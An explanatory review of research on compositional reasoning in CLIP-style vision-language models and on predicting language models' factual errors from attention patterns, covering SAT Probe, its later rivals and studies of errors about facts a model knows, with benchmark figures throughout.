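Some fall in scores is inevitable under the stricter test, since guessing also loses 16.7 points, though the paper emphasises how far scores fall. NegCLIP loses 16.6 points on replacements and 14.2 on swaps, and still scores higher than CLIP on both strict tests. The drop is much more informative for DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with hard negatives and captions written by a language model. Its score on replacements fell from 87.6% to 48.9%, almost to CLIP's level.

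A more specific sign of the problem is when the model ranks a false caption between the two true ones, because it has then treated two equivalent captions differently. On swaps, CLIP did this in 21.7% of cases and NegCLIP in 26.4%. On replacements, NegCLIP did slightly better than CLIP, with 21.5% against 23.2%. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on hard negatives correctly scored "brown grass" above "blue grass" but scored "chestnut grass" below both.

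To fix this, Kamath and colleagues had Llama-2 write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions, then fine-tuned CLIP on these together with hard negatives. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised strict accuracy by 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps. The share of replacement cases in which the false caption ranked between the true ones fell from 21.0% to 16.9%.

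The improvement is mostly limited to the kind of change the model was trained on. A model trained only on swaps scored 51.6% on the strict replacement test, and one trained only on replacements scored 55.6% on the strict swap test. The model trained on both kinds scored higher on each test. A model trained on hard positives without hard negatives also did poorly, presumably because it learned that changes never matter. Humans scored 97% on replacements and 100% on swaps.

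### Remedies from 2026

If hard negatives teach a model to recognise altered text, one solution is to avoid them. Li, Huang and Tian (2026) took this approach in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*. Their method, MACCO, hides the words for relations and attributes in a caption and trains CLIP to fill them in using the image. It also hides the corresponding parts of the image and reconstructs them using the caption.

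| | CLIP | Control | MACCO | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relations | 58.7% | 64.3% | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| ARO attributes | 62.7% | 66.2% | 68.5% | 71.7% |
| ARO order | 54.1% | 49.1% | 76.0% | 91.7% |
| SugarCrepe relations | 68.8% | 71.1% | 77.1% | 73.2% |
| SugarCrepe attributes | 70.8% | 77.7% | 79.1% | 80.0% |

NegCLIP scores higher than MACCO on all three ARO tests, but MACCO does better on SugarCrepe's relations. This is consistent with the view that part of NegCLIP's advantage on ARO comes from training on false captions like those in the benchmark. When Li and colleagues combined MACCO with NegCLIP's hard negatives, ARO relations rose to 80.2% but SugarCrepe relations fell to 74.9%. Most of MACCO's gain on SugarCrepe's attributes comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

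Wei and colleagues kept the hard negatives but tried to make the model's preference depend on the image. For a true caption T⁺ and a false caption T⁻, the margin for image I is

$$m(I) = s(I,T^{+}) - s(I,T^{-})$$

Here s(I, T) is the score of caption T with image I. Their training rewards a larger margin on the matching image than on an unrelated one. If the model adds the same bonus to a fluent caption whatever the image, the bonus appears in both margins and cancels out.

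Their full model also compares individual words with image patches. With CLIP's encoders unchanged, it scored 87% on ARO relations and 74% on attributes, compared with CLIP's 63% on each. On SugarCrepe, accuracy rose from 64% to 79% on swapped attributes and from 62% to 76% on swapped objects. NegCLIP scored 75% on both, so the new model leads it by only about four points on attributes and less than one on objects.

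The comparison with an unrelated image raised the average across 11 tests only from 70.7% to 71.1%. A much simpler method is enough for high scores on word order. Multiplying the caption vector by a matrix trained on hard negatives raised CLIP's score on COCO order from 48% to 90%.

Performance on spatial relations did not improve. On photographs from COCO, the full model scored 46% on a two-choice spatial test, about the same as CLIP and no better than guessing. Kang and colleagues' method, which trains on descriptions of where objects are, scored 72%. But it scored only 33% on COCO order, so success on one kind of composition doesn't guarantee success on another.

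*BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also left CLIP's encoders unchanged and matched words to image patches, but it limited each word's and patch's share of the match to keep the words from all matching the same region. The average of ARO's relation and attribute scores rose from 57.7% to 60.3%. The SugarCrepe score rose from 78.4% to 79.2%, which may be due to chance.

Song's team also found that a simpler matching method gained more on SugarCrepe (1.8 points) by favouring shorter captions. That advantage disappeared when they compared only captions of equal length. On equal-length captions with a replaced relation, the simpler method scored 4.1 points below CLIP, while BindCLIP scored 3.4 above it.

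### Generative multimodal models

Current vision-language models often feed many image vectors into a language model, which answers questions in text, instead of comparing one image vector with one caption vector. Attention can then connect individual words with parts of the image.

*MLLMCLIP* (August 2026) turned SugarCrepe into a two-choice question about which caption fits the image, with each pair of captions shown in both orders. Generative models scored consistently high, but versions fine-tuned to produce vectors for comparison, as CLIP does, did much worse. This supports the idea that reducing images and captions to vectors loses information about composition. But SugarCrepe is a weak test for generative models, because they contain strong language models and a model can score 82% on it without seeing the images.

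Chodavarapu measured this effect in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (November 2026) by replacing the image with a plain gray one. Each question has three answers, so guessing gives 33%. Three of the models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B, scored 55% to 59% with the image and 37% to 47% without it. On spatial questions they scored 40% to 51%, and the image added only 5 to 10 points.

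Some questions had answers similar to ARO's false captions, such as "the pants are wearing the man". On 500 of these, the three models and three older ones scored 67% to 95% with the image and 66% to 95% without it. With one wording of the prompt, every model did better without the image.

These are small open models, and the newest, InternVL3, dates from April 2025, so the scores don't indicate how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform. An automatic process generated the questions and no human checked them, so the test itself may contain some errors.

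Chodavarapu also fine-tuned three of the models on hard negatives. Accuracy on spatial questions from another benchmark, CV-Bench, rose from 63% to 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but only from 58% to 61% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 64% to 70% for Idefics2-8B. About two thirds of LLaVA-NeXT's gain appeared even for relation words that had occurred only in wrong answers during training, so the model had learned more than which words tend to be correct. Yet on true-or-false statements about spatial relations, none of the models gained more than about three points.

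## Predicting factual errors from a language model's attention

In their 2024 paper, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model would answer each question incorrectly, based on how strongly it attends to the key words in the question. Such predictions could help identify which answers to distrust, whereas a benchmark such as ARO measures how often models fail.

### Questions as constraints

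One of the paper's prompts sets two constraints on the answer. It must be a book by Ernest Hemingway, and it must have been published between 1923 and 1939. *A Farewell to Arms* (1929) meets both constraints. *The Old Man and the Sea* (1952) was published too late, and *The Great Gatsby* (1925) is by a different author.

The researchers define a factual question as a set of K constraints:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{(C_1, V_1), \dots, (C_K, V_K)\}$$

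C<sub>k</sub> holds the constraint tokens, here "Ernest Hemingway" for the first constraint and "1923-1939" for the second. The verifier V<sub>k</sub> is a function that returns 1 if an answer meets the constraint and 0 otherwise. An answer is wrong if any verifier returns 0.

For a birth year, the verifier checked whether the answer began with the recorded year. For a book, the researchers searched for the title in WikiData, a public database, and had GPT-3.5 check the author and date listed there. A title missing from WikiData counted as failing both constraints.

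Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts and ran them on all three sizes of Llama-2. Seven datasets have one constraint per question, such as the founding year of a football team or the performer of a song. The other three have two constraints and ask for books, Nobel Prize winners born in a given city, or words that start with one letter and end with another. The models were right more often about popular entities, as measured by the number of site links on their WikiData pages. On the word questions, accuracy was lower when few words fit both letters.

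### Weak attention and wrong answers

To test whether errors coincide with weak attention, the researchers measured the attention contribution from a player's name to the last token of the prompt. If a name had several tokens, they used the highest value, because the position of the important token varies between names. For "Kelly Oubre Jr.", the model attended mostly to "Oubre" and hardly at all to "Jr."

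On the birth-year questions, accuracy rose with the model's attention to the person's name. When only the larger of two models answered correctly, it had usually put relatively more attention on the name.

Attention also predicted how popular a player was. In all three models, a regression that used only attention weights ranked players left out of its training data with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.65 to their true popularity (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Weak attention may therefore partly indicate that the name is obscure.

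### How SAT Probe works

SAT Probe turns these attention weights into a prediction. For head h in layer ℓ, let A<sub>k</sub><sup>ℓ,h</sup> be the weight that the last token of the prompt puts on constraint k. The predicted probability that the answer meets the constraint is

$$\hat{P}(V_k = 1) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{\ell,h} w^{\ell,h} A_k^{\ell,h}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is logistic regression, a simple classifier. The sum runs over every head in every layer, and the function σ converts it into a probability. Training includes a penalty that pushes many of the learned numbers w to zero. The probe needs only the prompt, so it can score an answer before the model generates it.

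For a question with several constraints, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the answer meets each one. If the probe gives the Hemingway constraint 0.9 and the date constraint 0.3, the whole answer gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. This treats the constraints as independent, but they are not entirely independent, since an invented title fails both. The product may therefore be a poor estimate of the true probability and still rank answers well, and AUROC measures only the ranking.

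### How well it predicts errors

The table gives the AUROC of each predictor for the 70-billion-parameter model. "Both" is a probe that receives confidence as well as the attention weights. The researchers had popularity figures for only four datasets.

| | Answers correct | SAT Probe | Confidence | Both | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players' birth years | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
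| Football teams' founding years | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Film directors | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Song performers | 44% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Mother tongues | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | – |
| Citizenships | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 | – |
| Headquarters | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 | – |
| Books | 17% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 | – |
| Nobel Prize winners | 21% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | – |
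| Words with two given letters | 36% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |

Across all three model sizes, SAT Probe beat confidence in 12 of 30 comparisons, lost 17 and tied one. Confidence, which needs no training, is therefore the slightly better predictor overall. But the two make different mistakes, and combining them matched or beat both in 26 of 30.

The differences matter to anyone who wants to keep only the most reliable answers. When the largest model's birth-year answers were ranked by confidence, 1% of the top fifth were wrong, compared with 6% when they were ranked by SAT Probe. SAT Probe did better on words with two given letters, where 37% of the top fifth were wrong, compared with 53% for confidence.

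SAT Probe's best result, on mother tongues, should be read with some caution. It scored 0.98 for the smallest model too, compared with 0.89 for confidence. The smallest model got about 48% of mother tongues right and the two larger ones about 46%. On birth years, by contrast, accuracy rose sharply with size. If the mother-tongue errors came from missing knowledge, the larger models should have made fewer of them. Some may be correct answers that strict matching marked as wrong because their form was unexpected, and the probe may have learned to predict those.

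Popularity alone is hard to beat as a baseline because attention partly reflects it. For the largest model, the probe clearly beat popularity on songs (0.79 to 0.65) but barely beat it on football teams (0.77 to 0.76), where the probe may have detected little more than how well known the team was.

### Rare inputs and overconfidence

Zou did co-write a study of a related warning sign, how unusual an input is. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input x to a classifier as

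$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

P(x | y) is the probability of an input like x in class y. A picture is atypical if it is improbable in every class, as an origami hog would be for a model trained on photographs of animals. For a language model, the researchers measured atypicality by the negative log-probability of the prompt.

They found that predictions for atypical inputs were less accurate than predictions made with similar confidence for typical ones. Confidence became more accurate when they adjusted it for atypicality, for image classifiers and for Alpaca-7B, a language model they used to classify texts.

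In a test on photographs of skin conditions, the adjustment also changed which diagnosis the model preferred. After the adjustment, accuracy was 69% for the skin-tone group where the model did worst, higher than the 63% that two other methods reached for the group where they did best. The adjustment did not use information about skin tone.

SAT Probe and atypicality probably overlap, since a question about an obscure basketball player is also a rare input. Atypicality has the advantage that it can be estimated for a prompt without marked answers, though fitting the adjustment requires them.

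### What SAT Probe adds, and what it needs

Confidence gives one number for the whole answer, while SAT Probe can identify which constraint is likely to fail. For books, its AUROC with the largest model was 0.85 for the author and 0.82 for the date. It was much lower for some other constraints, such as 0.60 for whether a person had won a Nobel Prize.

The probe can also stop the model early when an answer is likely to be wrong. With the two smaller models, attention from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as attention from all of them. Stopping there would save about half the computing time on failed answers for most datasets. With the largest model, the later layers added useful information, so stopping early made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

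A separate probe for every kind of question would be impractical, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven single-constraint datasets. They describe it as competitive with the separate probes, though this is more accurate for the smaller models. For the largest model, using the shared probe instead of separate ones lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.69 on songs and from 0.77 to 0.71 on football teams, where popularity alone scored 0.76. Every relation in the test had also appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe would work on a new kind of question.

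Training the predictor requires hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong. Someone also has to identify the constraint tokens, which is easy in a fixed template but much harder in an ordinary conversation. The evidence is correlational because the researchers did not change the model's attention to see whether its answers improved. They left that experiment to future work.

### Newer detectors

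Several later methods avoid the need to identify constraint tokens. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how concentrated each head's attention is, wherever it falls. If a head distributes its attention over T tokens with weights P, the score is

$$\log T - H(P)$$

where H(P) is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. With ten tokens, the score is 0 if every token gets the same weight and about 2.3 if one token gets all of it. The method averages each head's score over the answer and feeds the averages to a logistic regression like SAT Probe's.

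For three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, AUROC was about 0.9 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, about 0.84 on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Removing the 50 most influential attention heads did not lower AUROC on TriviaQA, so the signal does not depend on a few heads.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents another detector, which uses attention sinks (tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their meaning). It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, ahead of several earlier attention-based methods.

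The useful signal may lie in attention to the most recent tokens rather than to the question. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compares right and wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA and finds a substantial difference only in attention to the two tokens just before the current one. But it measures attention while the model generates the answer, whereas SAT Probe uses the last token of the prompt, so both findings can be true.

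Detecting errors may also require fewer labels than it used to. The detector in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) compares an answer with its prompt, and worked almost as well with 50 examples as with more. One version needs no labeled answers because it relies on attention heads already known to copy text.

Other detectors read hidden states, the vectors that the layers compute for each token. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, predict errors before the model answers, as SAT Probe does. The "attention" in the title refers to their probe, which learns how much weight to give each token of the prompt. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong, instead of a single right-or-wrong label.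 This raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 for one model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but by less than 0.01 for another. Detectors that also used the answer did better, by up to 0.14 on HotpotQA.

More elaborate probes do not always beat simple measures. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) combined hidden states from every layer and improved on single-layer probes for most of their five models. On the newest model, Llama-3.1-8B, their best probe averaged an AUROC of 0.69, while the model's output uncertainty alone scored 0.70.

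In long answers, output probabilities can be almost useless. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, looked for false names, dates and citations in long texts. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.95 and a simpler linear one 0.90, while a measure based on token probabilities scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper gives identical figures for the probes' accuracy, so one of the two columns may be a mistake.)

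The main comparisons by van Dijk, Suresh's team, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev all leave out SAT Probe. Their models and questions also differ from those of the 2024 paper, so the scores don't show which method is best.

### Strong attention and wrong answers

A more serious objection is that a model can attend strongly to the right words and still be wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures how much information attention carries from the subject of a question to the last token in Llama-3-8B. For one class of errors, it carried as much as for correct answers. According to the study, internal states mainly reflect whether a model recalls knowledge about the subject rather than whether its answer is true.

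Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) support part of this account in *Do I Know This Entity?* by intervening on a model's hidden states. They found directions in these states that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Pushing the hidden state along these directions made the model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. It also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about the name to the last token.

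Recognition therefore affects attention, which could explain why SAT Probe's signal follows popularity. It would also explain why the signal misses some errors, since a model can recognise a person and retrieve the wrong fact. None of these experiments tested whether raising attention to the constraint tokens would make more answers correct.

#### Errors about facts the model knows

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models make mistakes when they have the knowledge they need. Each of their 2,925 questions names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. Their example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. A model may still choose Einstein because it strongly associates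 him with relativity.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the deciding fact for each scientist. The table gives results when the model did little or no reasoning before answering. The last column shows the share of errors where the model had answered both direct questions correctly.

| | Wrong choices | Errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 58% |
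| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 55% |

Gemini helped write the questions, which may have favoured it. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%, but made little difference to GPT-5.2's. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors, so the models could compare the facts when given them.

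These errors are hard to detect from the model's hidden states or uncertainty. On answers by Llama-3.1-8B, three detectors based on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and three based on uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58. A detector with access to the scientists' profiles reached 0.99.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found a similar gap between the information a model retains from its prompt and what it uses to answer. They assigned a word to a label, added filler text and a second label with another word, and asked for the first label's word. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, a probe could still read the right one from its hidden state 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Repeating the assignment near the question raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

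#### Changing the key words

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how individual phrases in the scientist questions influence the model. They replaced a phrase's vectors with an average vector, which removes its meaning, and measured how far the model's preference between the two scientists moved. It moved by an average of 0.45 log-probability per token for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones, so strong dependence on a phrase is no sign that an answer is correct. This challenges the idea behind SAT Probe, although the experiment measured the effect of phrases, not attention.

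Removing the most influential phrase had different effects on right and wrong answers. When the answer had been wrong, the model often relied on the correct evidence once the misleading phrase was gone, whereas when it had been right, the model usually became uncertain. A detector based on this difference had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions where the model had learned the relevant facts, compared with 0.73 for the best detector based on hidden states. Its AUROC on all the scientist questions was 0.79.

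The method needs two candidate answers and many runs of the model for each question. Using attention to choose which phrases to test can reduce the number of runs. When the researchers did this, AUROC on the questions with known facts fell only from 0.910 to 0.906. Attention was a good guide to which words might matter, but the researchers still had to remove those words to test whether they misled the model.

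Tong and colleagues attributed 35% of the errors on the full set of scientist questions to distracting context, but only 11% of those on TriviaQA, where they attributed 48% to wrong knowledge and 37% to missing knowledge. SAT Probe should work best on errors from missing knowledge, because the model pays little attention to unfamiliar names, and worst when the model confidently recalls something false.
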